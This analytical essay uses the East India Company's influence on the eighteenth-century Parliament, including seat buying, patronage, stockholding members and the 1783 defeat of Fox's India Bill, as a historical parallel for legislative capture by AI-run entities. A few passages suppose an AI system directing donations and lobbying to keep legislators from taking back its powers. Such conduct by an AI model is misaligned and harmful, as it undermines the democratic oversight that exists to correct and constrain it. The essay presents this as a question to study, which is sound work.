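# The East India Interest in Parliament and Legislative Capture by AI-Run Entities

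## The Company, the unreformed Parliament and the meaning of capture

The East India interest was the group of members of the British Parliament who had ties to the East India Company through service in India, Company office, or its stock, shipping or trade. They were not a party and often voted against each other. From the 1760s Parliament was trying to control the Company, which had come to rule a large part of India, and some of the members who would vote on this owed their fortunes to the Company. A similar difficulty could arise with businesses run by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, if those businesses gathered powers that a state later wanted back and had the means to influence the legislators whose votes the state needed.

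### A trading company that governed

The Company began in 1600, when Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter and a monopoly on English trade with the East. It established trading posts at Surat, Bombay, Madras and Calcutta during the seventeenth century, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. Its soldiers defeated the Nawab of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and a wider alliance at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, signed the Treaty of Allahabad, which gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes on his behalf in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. From then on, a company answerable to shareholders in London had a public revenue and an army to defend it.

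Parliament had not granted this power, so withdrawing it was awkward. The historical introduction to *The Government of India Act* traces British authority in India partly to the Crown and Parliament and partly to the Mughal emperor and other Indian rulers. Royal charters gave the Company its privileges in England, and successive Acts confirmed them, cut them back and finally transferred them to the Crown. The revenues of Bengal, however, came to the Company from Indian rulers. Reclamation, in which a state takes back powers held by a private body, therefore has to cover powers that the state never granted.

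Two assemblies governed the Company from its house in Leadenhall Street in the City of London. Anyone who bought its stock, including foreigners and women, could attend the stockholders' assembly, called the Court of Proprietors. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940) sets out the scale of votes in force by 1784. A Proprietor with £500 of stock could vote on a show of hands. In a ballot, which decided every important question, £1,000 gave one vote, £3,000 two, £6,000 three and £10,000 or more four. The very rich could evade the four-vote limit by splitting their stock, since £10,000 divided into separate holdings could give ten votes. There were 2,163 Proprietors in 1800. The number with four votes rarely exceeded sixty, and nearly all the largest holders lived in or around London.

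The Proprietors elected the Court of Directors, an executive of twenty-four. Each Director needed £2,000 of stock, served four years and then stood out for one. The sitting Directors circulated a "House List" recommending the six whose year out was ending, and the Proprietors nearly always returned them, so about thirty men held the office for life. Newcomers got in when a Director died or lost his qualification, and they needed a long canvass and the backing of a strong political connection. Philips distinguishes two main connections in the Company. The Indian interest consisted of men who had come home from India with fortunes, whom the public called nabobs, and their relatives. The City and Shipping interest consisted of the merchants, bankers and shipowners who made their living from the Company's business in London. Both interests also had members in Parliament.

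Directorships were worth the trouble because they came with patronage, the power to appoint people to paid posts, which a Director could exchange for political support. Between 1793 and 1812 the Directors appointed an average of about 40 writers (the Company's civil servants), 240 army cadets and 30 assistant surgeons a year. People who helped in a canvass often expected a share of this patronage. Sweny Toone, a retired Bengal officer who became a Director in 1798, opened his first letter after the election with the words "I do not get any patronage until January."

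Until 1784 the Proprietors could overrule the Directors, and *The 'Little Parliament'* (Bowen, 2009) calls their General Court the Company's ultimate sovereign body. Bowen also notes that historians have usually described the Court as corrupt and disorderly, as they once described the House of Commons. The two bodies were similar enough that politicians could easily operate in both. Between 1788 and 1800 the minister Henry Dundas swayed Directors' elections by influencing the Proprietors. For much of that time he presided over the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the Company after 1784. Lucy Sutherland's 1952 history, as summarised in UCL's *Annotated Guide to a Selection of East India Company Histories*, describes a corporation that both influenced Westminster politics and was influenced by it. Any account of the Company capturing Parliament therefore has to allow for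 ministers' attempts to capture the Company, which had some success.

### How men came to sit in the Commons

A bill became law only if the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the king all agreed to it. The king also chose the ministers, who needed both his support and Parliament's to stay in office. The Lords consisted of hereditary peers, bishops and a group elected by the Scottish peers from among themselves. The Commons had 558 members: 489 for England, 45 for Scotland and 24 for Wales. English boroughs returned about 400 of them, and the distribution of these boroughs was centuries old. Until 1821 Cornwall sent 44 members, one fewer than the whole of Scotland, while Manchester and Birmingham sent none.

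In some boroughs most men could vote, and in others only a handful could. ECPPEC's *FAQs*, a guide from a research project on eighteenth-century polls, distinguishes two types of borough that contemporaries complained of. A rotten borough had shrunk to very few voters but still returned two members. In a pocket borough, a single family that owned much of the property, or a single dominant employer such as the Admiralty, could steer the voters. Voting was public, so a landlord or employer could see who had obeyed. Many of these patrons sat in the Lords. According to History Home, peers were all great landowners and dominated local politics.

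Patrons gave some seats to relatives and followers and sold others. Members drew no salary, so a buyer was paying for standing, access to ministers, or a vote he could use. In December 1767 Lord Chesterfield offered a dealer in boroughs £2,500 for a seat for his son. Samuel Romilly, a lawyer, later paid the Duke of Norfolk £5,000 for a seat at Horsham. In his diary, quoted in Prospect's *The way we were running for election*, Romilly condemned the purchase of seats as detestable but defended it as almost the only way in for a man of his position who meant to be independent. He had no hope of winning a popular election, and a member placed by a great lord had to vote as the lord directed. By Romilly's reasoning, a nabob who bought his seat was freer than a duke's nominee. The price the nabob paid is evidence that he was rich and wanted to sit in Parliament, but it is very weak evidence of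 how he would vote on India.

The law treated the bribing of voters more severely. An Act of 1729 made every voter swear, on demand, that he had received no money or office for his vote, and set a penalty of £500 for each offence. Knights finds in *Electoral Corruption in the Long Eighteenth Century* that such laws changed little. At Shaftesbury in 1774 two nabobs, Francis Sykes and Thomas Rumbold, had a man dressed as Mr Punch pass money to voters through a hole in the wall of an inn, which let the voters deny that a candidate or agent had given them anything. Gifts were also part of ordinary social life, and legal advice of 1841 held that a gift counted as bribery only if the giver meant it to influence the vote.

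East India money was a newer worry than the influence of the Crown. Since the 1670s critics had attacked "placemen", members who held paid government posts, and had proposed bills to exclude them; one such bill passed the Commons in 1739 but failed in the Lords. In 1782 the prime minister, Lord North, had to assure the king that £103,765 spent on elections had not gone on bribes. Knights suggests that this anxiety peaked perhaps in the 1780s, when ministers first proposed to take the Company's patronage away from it. Someone had to control appointments to thousands of Indian posts. A member could oppose the transfer because the Company paid him or because he feared what a minister would do with the posts, and his vote would look the same either way.

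The darkest picture of this system also rests on a few famous cases. John Phillips (2014), in *The Structure of Electoral Politics in Unreformed England*, complains that writers have repeatedly cited the same ones, such as the patron's borough of Old Sarum and the £20,000 that the Tories spent in Oxfordshire in 1754, and used them as an excuse to dismiss the rest. Westminster, by contrast, had thousands of voters.

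### What counts as capture

Legislative capture is a lasting shift in a legislature's decisions away from the public interest and towards a special interest, caused by that interest's own actions. This adapts a definition for regulators from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), where Carpenter and Moss say that their definition extends to legislatures.

Bribery is payment for a particular act. It can be a means of capture, but a bribed member may have intended to vote that way anyway, and an interest can capture a legislature without bribes by finding posts for members' sons or filling seats with its own people. Ordinary representation also differs from capture. A member for a port who argues for shipowners is doing what his voters sent him to do, and other members can weigh his case against competing ones. Agreement on the merits is the hardest to distinguish from capture, because a stockholder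 who sincerely thinks a bill is dangerous will speak and vote as a hired man would.

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things. The accuser must first give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough for a critic to show it wrong. The accuser must then provide evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest. Finally, the accuser must show that the special interest intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss insist that benefit alone does not prove capture, because a rule may benefit an industry by accident, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of serving the public well.

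Each condition is harder to meet for the Company than it looks. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways of measuring the public interest, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and calculations of welfare, without choosing between them. Majority choices are little help in a country where perhaps one adult in twenty could vote, and no help for the people of Bengal. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a third measure, the purposes that elected legislators have written into statute. This works for an agency accused of ignoring its statute, but not for a legislature, because the statute itself may be the product of capture. The remaining measure is welfare, and the argument is then about whether the Company was solvent and whether its servants plundered the people they taxed. The parliamentary committees of the early 1770s severely criticised the Company, and their reports provide a benchmark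 from the time.

Some scholars doubt that this can ever be rigorous. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* points out that including a value judgement in the definition of capture has kept researchers from identifying it objectively. Carpenter and Moss accept that claims about the common good remain open to dispute, and ask only that the author state and defend one. Their reply is fair, but it makes the disagreement explicit without settling it. A reader who thinks that Company rule was better for Bengal than rule by ministers' friends will find less capture in the same record.

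The second condition is harder to prove when an interest is accused of blocking a law, because a law that Parliament never passed leaves no before and after to compare. The historian has to argue that the law would have passed, or passed sooner or in a stronger form, if the interest had done nothing. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for influence that leaves rules weaker than the public interest requires, and they treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new system. If an Act to control the Company passed late and much weakened, it could well be a case of weak capture.

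Quotations from the period are weak evidence of intent and cause. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator, because such a body would come round to the railways' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested man predicted. Much of the famous testimony about the nabobs is weak evidence for a similar reason, since it records what people feared. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes the fear that returned Company servants, their agents and those who took their bribes would form an unbeatable interest in Parliament. That fear had some basis, as events in Shaftesbury showed. But a nabob who bought a seat for social position,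 or to protect himself from an inquiry, was acting for himself, and his purchase counts towards capture by the Company only if he then used the seat on the Company's behalf.

### AI-run entities and the question

An AI-run entity is a company or similar legal body in which an AI system makes the main decisions, such as what to sell, which contracts to accept and where to spend the surplus, including on politics. The entity still fits the definition if a person signs the filings and holds the bank account but routinely approves whatever the system proposes. In borderline cases, a sensible test is how often a person refuses a proposal.

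A company that makes AI but is controlled by human directors and executives falls outside the definition, no matter how much of its daily work its models do. When such a company lobbies against a rule, people are pursuing their own and their shareholders' advantage, as shipowners did in 1784. Its conduct can show which channels of influence are open and what they cost, but not how an AI system would use them.

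Carpenter and Moss wrote their condition of intent for people. One can apply it to an AI system without deciding whether the system has a mind, by asking whether it selected a donation or a message because of the expected effect on legislators' votes. The evidence would be its instructions and the logs of its planning, much as letters are the evidence for the Directors. The condition is harder to apply when an owner asks only for steady profits and the system turns to lobbying as a means to them, because the spending was deliberate but no human intended to influence the legislature.

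Unlike the Company's friends, an AI system cannot sit in Parliament and vote, so an AI-run entity would have to influence Parliament from outside, through money, lobbying and persuasion.

The question for both the Company and AI-run entities is whether they can keep their power by influencing the legislators who would have to vote to take it back. The suspected mechanism is a loop in which power over territory or markets yields money and posts, these win votes, and the votes protect the power. Each link needs its own evidence, and in the Company's case each has a rival explanation. Ministers may have left the Company in place because the Treasury wanted its payments, because they had nobody else to govern Bengal, or because Parliament trusted the Crown with Indian patronage even less than it trusted the Directors.

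## Company money in parliamentary seats: counts of members, stockholdings and payments

Money made in India could protect the Company's power there only if some of it reached the people who voted on bills. The simplest way to look for it is to count the members of the House of Commons who had ties to the Company. Several historians have done this, and their totals range from nineteen to over a hundred, partly because the number changed between the 1760s and the 1800s and partly because they used different rules about whom to include.

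### Who belongs on the list

During the general election of 1761, the diarist Horace Walpole complained that every borough was under attack from "West Indians, conquerors, nabobs, and admirals". He had not counted them, but later writers took up the idea. D. A. Winstanley, in *Personal and Party Government*, noted how many members of the new Parliament had never sat before, and thought many of them had "probably" grown rich in India. J. M. Holzman's *The Nabobs in England* (1926) described newly rich men who set off a fierce class conflict by buying up estates and pocket boroughs. It was still the only full-length study of the nabobs when *Our Execrable Banditti* (1984) reviewed the subject.

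Sir Lewis Namier and his followers replaced this impression with counts. They used collective biography, which means writing a short life of every member, with details such as his family, occupation, money and patron, and then counting the men who share a feature. In 1964 Namier and John Brooke published the results for the whole Commons in the three-volume *The House of Commons 1754–1790*. According to *Our Execrable Banditti*, this research disproved the story of an East Indian onslaught. Only a handful of new members came in from India at the elections of 1761 and 1768, and they did not form a coherent lobby.

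Collective biography depends on identifying people correctly, and the printed sources are full of mistakes. Parker (1977), in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790*, applied the same format to the 138 men who served as Directors in those years. He found that a much-used Victorian list had left out two Directors, Richard Atkinson and Robert Jones, and included a Joseph Bosanquet who never existed. Philips compiled lists of East India members for every Parliament from 1780 to 1834 and kept doubtful men separate. For example, a William Richardson sat for County Armagh, and a William Richardson had gone out to Madras as a writer in 1779. Philips could not prove that they were the same person, so he put the member under "possible" instead of in the main list.

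The larger differences between the counts come from how each defines the East India interest. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, counts members who had been to India and finds only nineteen among those elected in 1768, seven of them Directors. Philips uses a stake in the Company as his test, so he includes the whole City and Shipping interest, ships' captains among them, whether or not they had been to India. He also includes relatives of men who had served there, but leaves out members whose only connection was owning stock. A third count, in *The East India Company, Britain and India 1770–1790* (2013), covers only nabobs.

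| Date | Members | Who counts | Share of the House | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1768 election | 19 | Men who had been to India | 3% | Bowen |
| November 1783 | 58 | 31 returned servants and relatives; 27 City and Shipping | 10% | Philips |
| July 1784 | 60 | Same rule: 32 and 28 | 11% | Philips |
| 1784 to 1790 | about 45 | Nabobs only | 8% | *The East India Company, Britain and India 1770–1790* |
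| August 1802 | 95 | Same rule as 1783 | 14% | Philips |
| October 1806 | 103 | Same rule as 1783 | 16% | Philips |
| Elections of 1830 to 1834 | 62, falling to 45 | Same rule as 1783 | 9%, falling to 7% | Philips |

The shares allow for the hundred Irish members who joined in 1801 and brought the House to 658.

The number of members with Indian experience of their own seems to have changed much less between 1768 and 1783 than the table's totals, which show the East India interest tripling. Philips lists 31 members of the Indian interest in November 1783, but includes about a dozen of them because of a relative, which leaves roughly nineteen who had served in India themselves. This number is not exactly comparable with Bowen's figure, because some of Philips's City and Shipping members had also sailed east.

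The Indian interest had 32 members in July 1784, while "about 45" nabobs sat between 1784 and 1790, probably because the lower figure covers only a single month. Members died or resigned and others won by-elections, and by 1790 Philips's list for that Parliament had 41 names under the Indian interest. The choice of period can therefore make the group look larger or smaller.

The rise from 60 to 103 members between 1784 and 1806 is more reliable, because Philips counted by the same rule throughout and their share of the House rose along with their number. This is therefore the best period for examining whether their numbers affected policy.

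### Buying a way in

Lord Chesterfield's letter of December 1767, about the seat he wanted for his son, is the usual evidence that Indian money pushed up the price of seats. A dealer in boroughs laughed at his offer of £2,500 and told him that rich East and West Indians had secured every borough at £3,000 at least, many at £4,000, and two or three at £5,000. The dealer had reason to exaggerate the competition, and he grouped Caribbean sugar planters with men from Bengal. Only nineteen of the members elected a few months later had been to India, so East Indians can hardly have controlled the supply of seats, although a few rich bidders could have raised the price for everyone else. *The East India Company, Britain and India 1770–1790* accepts that nabobs paid above the going rate, but treats their wider effect on the cost of entering politics as a contemporary allegation.

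Most Company servants who returned from India never tried to enter Parliament. *Our Execrable Banditti* cites P. J. Marshall's *East Indian Fortunes* (1976) for the finding that most nabobs were content to live as minor country gentlemen. An ambitious minority bought seats, most prominently Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey.

Clive drew £30,000 a year from the land revenues of Bengal under a grant called a *jagir*. One year's income from it would have paid for twelve seats at the price Chesterfield had offered, or six at the highest price the dealer quoted. Clive's first attempt to win a seat, at the Cornish borough of Mitchell in the 1750s, failed. According to Philips's *Clive in the English Political World, 1761–64* (1948), Lord Sandwich put Clive forward, and the Duke of Newcastle persuaded two great Cornish families to oppose him. Clive's fortune helped him win the vote, but his opponent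 petitioned the Commons to overturn the result. A committee found for Clive, but Newcastle, a minister with a majority, got the whole House to reverse the committee's decision, and Clive lost the seat.

Clive did better by buying land. By November 1762 he had a secure following at Shrewsbury, and in 1767 he bought Walter Waring's estates at Bishop's Castle, a small borough in the same county. His family dominated the borough from the election of 1768 until 1818. Philips lists William Clive as a member for Bishop's Castle in every Parliament from 1780 to 1812. Henry Strachey, a former Company servant, held the other seat in several of those Parliaments. An estate cost more than a single seat, but the buyer could use it at every election and leave it to his heirs.

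The benefit to the Company from this purchase is less clear. Philips marks both Bishop's Castle members of 1796 to 1802 as opponents of William Pitt's government, in which Dundas ran Indian affairs. The Clives had used money from Bengal to become a landed family with two votes in the Commons, and they used those votes much as other landed families did.

### Stock and posts

A member who owned Company stock had an interest in the Company without making any bargain with it. Popular accounts sometimes put the share of members who owned stock at a quarter or more. Checking this properly would require comparing the Company's stock ledger with a list of members on the same date. Philips left members whose only tie was stock out of his lists and gives only a range for them, saying they seldom numbered more than a hundred, which is 18 per cent of a House of 558. If all 60 East India members of 1784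 also held stock, a generous assumption, the usual ceiling rises to 160, or 29 per cent. The same calculation for the peak of 1806 gives 31 per cent. A quarter is therefore possible in a high year, but 40 per cent is well above what Philips found. His lists begin in 1780, so they can't be used to check claims about the Company's financial crisis of 1772.

Most holders had only a modest income at stake. The Act of 1784 fixed the dividend at 8 per cent and the Act of 1793 at 10½ per cent, so £1,000 of stock paid £80 a year and later £105. A member with this much stock could not raise his dividend by voting for the Directors on ordinary business. He had reason to worry only when a bill threatened the Company's existence or finances, which is when stockholders in the Commons could matter.

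Ministers also used stock to gain influence within the Company. John Robinson, who managed elections for Lord North, guided the ministry's purchases of stock, some of which was held by a Proprietor named Maclean. Each holding gave ministers another vote inside the Company. A list of members who held stock would not show which of them spoke for the Company in Parliament and which helped the Treasury manage it.

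Directors could use posts in India to win goodwill when offering cash would have been awkward. Robert Jones, one of the two Directors missing from the Victorian list, endorsed a petition asking the Company to appoint Robert Ray as a writer. Ray was Lord Sandwich's illegitimate son, and he believed that his father had rewarded Jones with the parliamentary seat for Huntingdon. The endorsement survives in the Company's records, but the only evidence of the exchange is Ray's belief. If Ray was right, Jones gained his seat by using a Company appointment rather than his own money.

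The supply of such favours grew quickly. Philips's figures show that the Directors appointed an average of 134 army cadets a year between 1793 and 1797, and 338 a year between 1798 and 1805, when the governor-general Lord Wellesley was conquering new territory. The number of East India members also rose, to 95 in 1802 and to its peak in 1806. But Philips also reports that the Directors steadily opposed Wellesley's conquests, although every conquest gave them more posts to hand out, which is evidence against simply attributing the rise in members to cadetships. A father who wanted a cadetship for his son might well have tried to please a Director with a seat nearby, but nobody has counted the votes obtained in this way.

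### Did they vote together?

Contemporaries feared that East India members formed a bloc. In 1784 the *Public Advertiser* claimed that a "Bengal Club" had brought 74 supporters of Pitt into the House. The club denied it, and the number is too high, since Philips could find only 60 East India members of every kind after that election, some of them Pitt's opponents. Edmund Burke later spoke of East Indians who had united in "one great, and in my opinion, formidable club". Philips established that the club existed and that men outside Parliament belonged to it, but he found no evidence to settle whether it was a political organisation or a place to dine.

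Beside most names in his lists, he printed a letter showing support for the government or the opposition, which he worked out from division lists, newspapers and private papers. The list for August 1818 to February 1820, under Lord Liverpool's ministry, contains 69 men. Forty are marked for the government and 14 for the opposition, while 15 have no clear mark. The Indian interest and the City and Shipping interest split similarly, with 20 government supporters in each and eight opponents in one and six in the other.

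The lean of nearly three to one towards the government does not by itself show that these members acted as a block. Liverpool had a majority, so many members of any kind would have had the same mark, and rich men with business before ministers had reasons to support whoever was in office. The marks also record a general attachment to a side, not how anyone voted on a question about India.

The list for 1802 to 1806 is more revealing, because three ministries held office in those years and Philips marked which side many of the members took at five dates. William Devaynes and Sir Hugh Inglis, both Directors, supported the governments of Henry Addington and Pitt and went into opposition when Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox took over in 1806. Sir Henry Fletcher, a former chairman of the Company, and Sir John Frederick did the reverse. The four split along party lines both before and after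 the change of ministry. If a common tie to the Company had governed their votes, they would have been on the same side.

Quarrels over India divided them further. The Parliament elected in 1784 included Philip Francis, who had fought Governor-General Warren Hastings in Bengal and campaigned against him in Britain, and John Scott, whom Hastings employed as his agent. Philips counts both men in the Indian interest.

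Twenty years earlier, the main contest had been between Clive and Laurence Sulivan, the leading Director. Clive commanded a small group of friends in the Commons, and in November 1763 he authorised Lord Powis to give them their instructions whenever he was ill. Critics of the nabobs feared this kind of discipline. But the Directors under Sulivan had stopped paying Clive's *jagir* (his pension), and he wanted the ministry's help in getting it back. He was therefore using the best-organised East Indian votes of the early 1760s against the men in charge of the Company, for his own financial benefit.

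*The East India Company, Britain and India 1770–1790* concludes that the nabobs never acted as a combined interest group, and that this limited their ability to affect legislation on India. The evidence from individual members supports this for the period it covers. Philips, writing about the whole East India interest between 1784 and 1834, agrees that its members seldom co-operated on general politics, but argues that on Indian questions they often took their own line and put great pressure on the government. The City and Shipping members held together better than the returned servants throughout, and Philips thinks their weight markedly affected how Addington and later Grenville treated the Company.

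These two judgments are compatible because they concern different groups. One is about men who came home from India separately, often as enemies, and wanted different things. The other is mainly about merchants and shipowners who lived in or near London and depended on the same contracts. Shared business is a more plausible basis for common action than a shared past in Bengal, even though satirists and newspapers concentrated on the nabobs.

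Philips argues that the Directors' power against the government rose and fell in proportion to the number of East India members. Both were highest between 1802 and 1806 and lowest in the early 1830s. The match is striking, but it consists of only one rise and one fall over fifty years. Ministries changed quickly in the years when the Directors were strongest, and a weak minister may give way to any organised group. The causation could also run the other way, because a thriving Company made more men rich enough to sit in Parliament.

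The debates of 1833 are a useful check on the East India interest's influence, because the Company's charter was up for renewal and its trade was about to end. Attendance in the Commons rarely exceeded 150, so the 45 or so East India members could have formed almost a third of the House if they had all come. When the Director Robert Cutlar Fergusson presented the Company's petition, half of the members present walked out and the others made too much noise for him to be heard. Philips remarks that even the Company interest had no noticeable effect as clause after clause passed. The City and Shipping members did not use whatever discipline they had shown under Addington. But the Proprietors had already accepted ministers' terms, which included a guaranteed dividend, so many of them may have seen nothing left to fight for.

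### Influence that left no vote

The Company's best-documented payments date from long before it ruled any large territory. In 1695 a Commons committee examined its books and found that it had spent more than £80,000 in 1693 on what was recorded as "special service". Sir Thomas Cooke, who was governor at the time and also the member for Colchester, refused to explain where the money had gone, and the Commons sent him to the Tower of London. The inquiry also led the Commons to impeach the Duke of Leeds, Lord President of the Council and one of the king's chief ministers, on a charge of taking more than 5,000 guineas to help the Company get its charter confirmed. The case never came to trial, because an essential witness, a servant of the duke, had left the country and the session ended.

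A list of members with Company ties would include Cooke but not Leeds, who sat in the Lords and needed no tie to the Company beyond the money. The Company wanted a charter from the Crown, so it sought help from men close to the king. Historians know about the payments because a committee saw the accounts, not from the names and seats of members, which would not have revealed them.

The lists also miss some members with financial links to India. Robert Mackreth, a former waiter at White's, a London club, married the proprietor's daughter, came to own the club, and became the member for Castle Rising. Sir Thomas Rumbold, a governor of Madras, sent part of his Indian fortune home through Mackreth, though Mackreth may never have cast a vote with Rumbold in mind. Mackreth had neither served in India nor belonged to the Company's City circle, and he is not among the East India members that Philips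 identified.

Private persuasion is harder still to trace. Bowen describes a House in which most members lacked even elementary knowledge of India, although plenty of printed material was available. The nineteen members who had been to India might therefore have had influence out of proportion to their number, and they would have exerted most of it in conversation. Surviving letters record some of the dealings between Company men and ministers. Clive asked Newcastle to make his relative Maskelyne a commissioner of taxes, and Sulivan asked for the prime minister's secretary to attend the hearing of his election petition. Both were requests for personal favours, and neither would have appeared in a division list.

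Lists of members also do not record the bills that nobody proposed. According to Bowen, few members before 1772 or 1773 would have accepted that Parliament had any part in making policy for India. They preferred to treat the trouble there as an internal matter for the Company. This view suited the Directors very well, but Bowen attributes it to members' unfamiliarity with India, and few East Indians sat in the House at that date. If the Company's friends encouraged the view, they could have done so without a vote.

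Philips found that the Board of Control and the Company's two chairmen drew up the charter bills of 1793, 1813 and 1833 in detail before Parliament saw them, so much of the bargaining took place outside Parliament. A concession won at that stage reached the Commons as part of a government bill, and a member who voted for it was simply supporting the ministry.

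## The defeat of Fox's East India Bill in 1783

In 1783, unlike at the later charter renewals, ministers attacked the Company without first reaching an agreement with it. Charles James Fox, who had governed since April in coalition with his old opponent Lord North, introduced his East India Bill on 18 November. George III detested both men. The Commons passed the bill by two to one on 8 December, the Lords rejected it on 17 December, and the king dismissed the ministry the following night. An unusually full record of petitions, private letters, canvass papers and division figures survives from these weeks, which makes it possible to compare the Company's actions with the king's.

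### What the bill would have changed

Under the bill, seven commissioners would replace the Directors and Proprietors as rulers of the Company. They would control its territories, revenues and trade for four years, along with the patronage that came with them. Nine assistant directors would handle commercial business under the commissioners' orders. The Act would name all sixteen men, and the king could remove a commissioner only if either House of Parliament asked him to.

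Fox announced the sixteen names on 3 December. All were personal friends of Fox and North or strong supporters of the ministry, and one of the seven commissioners was North's son. Some also knew Indian affairs, since Sir Henry Fletcher was the Company's sitting chairman and Robert Gregory had been chairman before him. A later historian joked that the men were better known at Brooks's, Fox's London club, than at the India House, but Philips, in *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937), rejected the remark as wrong.

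A second bill dealt with land in India and aimed to end Company servants' custom of taking "presents" from Indians. It was an essential part of the plan, but people arguing about the first bill seldom mentioned it.

Fox claimed that he had introduced the bill out of necessity. The Company had fallen behind on its payments to the government and asked the Treasury for more time. Two Commons committees had also been reporting on misgovernment in India since 1781.

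### Burke's case and the reply to it

Edmund Burke drafted most of the bill, according to Wilkinson's *India Bill*. He gave its fullest defence on 1 December, when the House was deciding whether to go into committee, and published the speech in 1784 as *Mr. Burke's speech, on the 1st December 1783*.

Opponents said the bill violated the Company's charter. Burke replied that Magna Carta limited the power of rulers, while the Company's charter created a monopoly and gave the Company power over other people. He argued that such power was a trust for the benefit of the people under it, not private property, and that a trustee who abused it could lose it. Because Parliament had granted the charter, it was responsible for what the Company did with it. The Company had paid for its privileges, but in Burke's view Parliament had no right to sell its duty of supervision.

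Burke accepted that Parliament should not set a charter aside lightly, and named four conditions for doing so. The matter had to be important, the abuse had to be great, the abuse had to be habitual and not accidental, and the chartered body, as constituted, had to be incapable of curing it. He then tried to prove that the Company's case met each condition, relying largely on the committees' reports. He described the Indian rulers the Company had betrayed, the treaties it had broken, and the provinces its servants had plundered before going home.

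The last condition rested on a theory of capture inside the Company. Burke argued that rich men bought stock to get votes, and used those votes to protect people who had made fortunes in India or were still making them, rather than to protect the stock itself. His recent example was the attempt to recall Warren Hastings, the Governor-General. The Commons called for the recall in May 1782 and the Directors agreed to it that autumn, but the Proprietors overruled them. If the voters were friends of the men who needed punishing, the Company could not reform itself.

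Burke denied that the bill created any patronage. He argued that the posts already existed, and that the bill would transfer them from people who had abused them to commissioners whom Parliament had chosen openly. The commissioners' fixed term would stop the Crown from controlling them by threatening dismissal.

The Company objected on grounds of property. Its petition, which the House of Lords received on 9 December, protested that the bill would continue "a Trade at their Risk, but without their Consent or Controul". Burke's distinction between power and property does not fully answer this, because the commissioners would take over the ships and warehouses as well as the government of Bengal. The Proprietors had supplied the capital and would bear any losses, but they would no longer choose the managers. Misrule in Bengal was a good reason to take away the territories but a much weaker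 reason to take away the tea sales. Pitt added that if a majority could do this to the Company, no charter in the kingdom was safe, including that of the Bank of England.

Even people who despised the Company could object to the bill because of the patronage. As commissioners, Fox's friends would control thousands of posts for four years, whoever was in office. The posts would help Fox keep his majority if he stayed in power and sustain him in opposition if he fell. New ministers could not take them back without the support of a House of Parliament. The power to remove commissioners gave little protection as long as the majority that had appointed them lasted. Burke saw the fixed term as a way to make the commissioners independent of the Crown, while Pitt thought it would leave them dependent on Fox alone.

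Wilkinson calls the fears about patronage exaggerated, and they may have been, since the commissioners' term was limited and an election was due before it ended. But the proposed commissioners all came from one side, which gave honest opponents a specific reason to object. This weakens any inference that the Company bought the votes against the bill.

### The Company's campaign

The Company's Directors were divided over the bill. Sir William James, one of the oldest, died as it appeared, reportedly from the shock of reading it. Of the other 23, 14 vigorously opposed the bill and nine supported Fox, including Fletcher. The Proprietors opposed it almost unanimously. Their anger forced Fletcher to resign as chairman and Director, and two other Directors, Jacob Wilkinson and Stephen Lushington, thought it wise to refuse the posts of assistant director that Fox had offered them.

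The Proprietors set up a committee to defend the Company, chaired by Richard Atkinson. On 3 December the Company printed a statement of its finances, *At a General Court of the United Company of Merchants of England* (1783). An unnamed member of Parliament and some Proprietors also had a report of the Commons debates printed, with an address to "the Commercial World". The campaign appealed to other chartered bodies, which had reason to worry about their own privileges. The City of London petitioned the Lords against the bill, and the Proprietors later voted their thanks to towns that had sent addresses to the king or instructed their members to oppose it.

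Caricatures reached people who did not read accounts. James Sayers drew Fox as "Carlo Khan", riding in triumph to the Company's door on an elephant with North's face. Pitt later gave Sayers several paid posts, including that of Marshal of the Court of Exchequer. According to Philips, the Company paid to circulate another print, which showed Fox as Samson carrying off the ruins of the India House.

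In the Lords, the Company relied on lawyers and accountants. Two barristers appeared for the Company and two for its Directors. On 15 December they examined the Company's officers, whose answers are printed at length in the House of Lords Journal. The accountant said that the Company's wars between 1750 and 1765 had cost it about £5.1 million beyond its revenues, after an allowance for trade. Its gains from the territories between 1765 and 1780 came to £3.6 million, and it had paid the government nearly £2.5 million. Counsel wanted to show that the Company had bought its empire at its own expense and had shared the proceeds with the public.

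The figures could overstate the Company's wealth. A treasury officer swore that it had £609,954 in cash, but £280,575 of this consisted of its own bonds, which buyers had used as payment at its sales and which it meant to reissue. Its accountant admitted that many items were estimates. On 17 December, the Lords rejected Fox's bill and gave a first reading to another that would allow the Company more time to pay what it owed the public.

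Counsel finished speaking on 16 December. By then, other people had been counting the Lords' votes for nearly two weeks. One of counsel's speeches soon went on sale for one shilling and sixpence as *The speech of Mr. Hardinge* (1784).

### A comfortable majority in the Commons

The best-known division figure, 217 to 103, belongs to 1 December, though historians attach it to different stages of the bill. Philips gives it for the second reading, but the Commons debated the second reading on 27 November. Burke's speech of 1 December was on the next step, the question of going into committee. *A complete and authentic detail of the several debates* (1784) covers the Commons debates of 27 November and 1 and 8 December and lists the divisions.

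| Date in 1783 | House | Question | For the bill | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | Commons | Second-reading debate | 229 | 120 |
| 1 December | Commons | Going into committee | 217 | 103 |
| 8 December | Commons | Passing the bill | 208 | 102 |
| 15 December | Lords | Adjourning the hearing of counsel | 79 | 87 |
| 17 December | Lords | Sending the bill to committee | 76 | 95 |

Most East India members supported Fox at first. In November 1783, by Philips's count, 20 of the 31 members of the Indian interest supported him and seven opposed him. In the City and Shipping interest, 21 supported him and six opposed him. When the bill appeared, six of his supporters in each group deserted him. This left him with 29 of the 58 members, against 25 opponents and four whose position is unclear.

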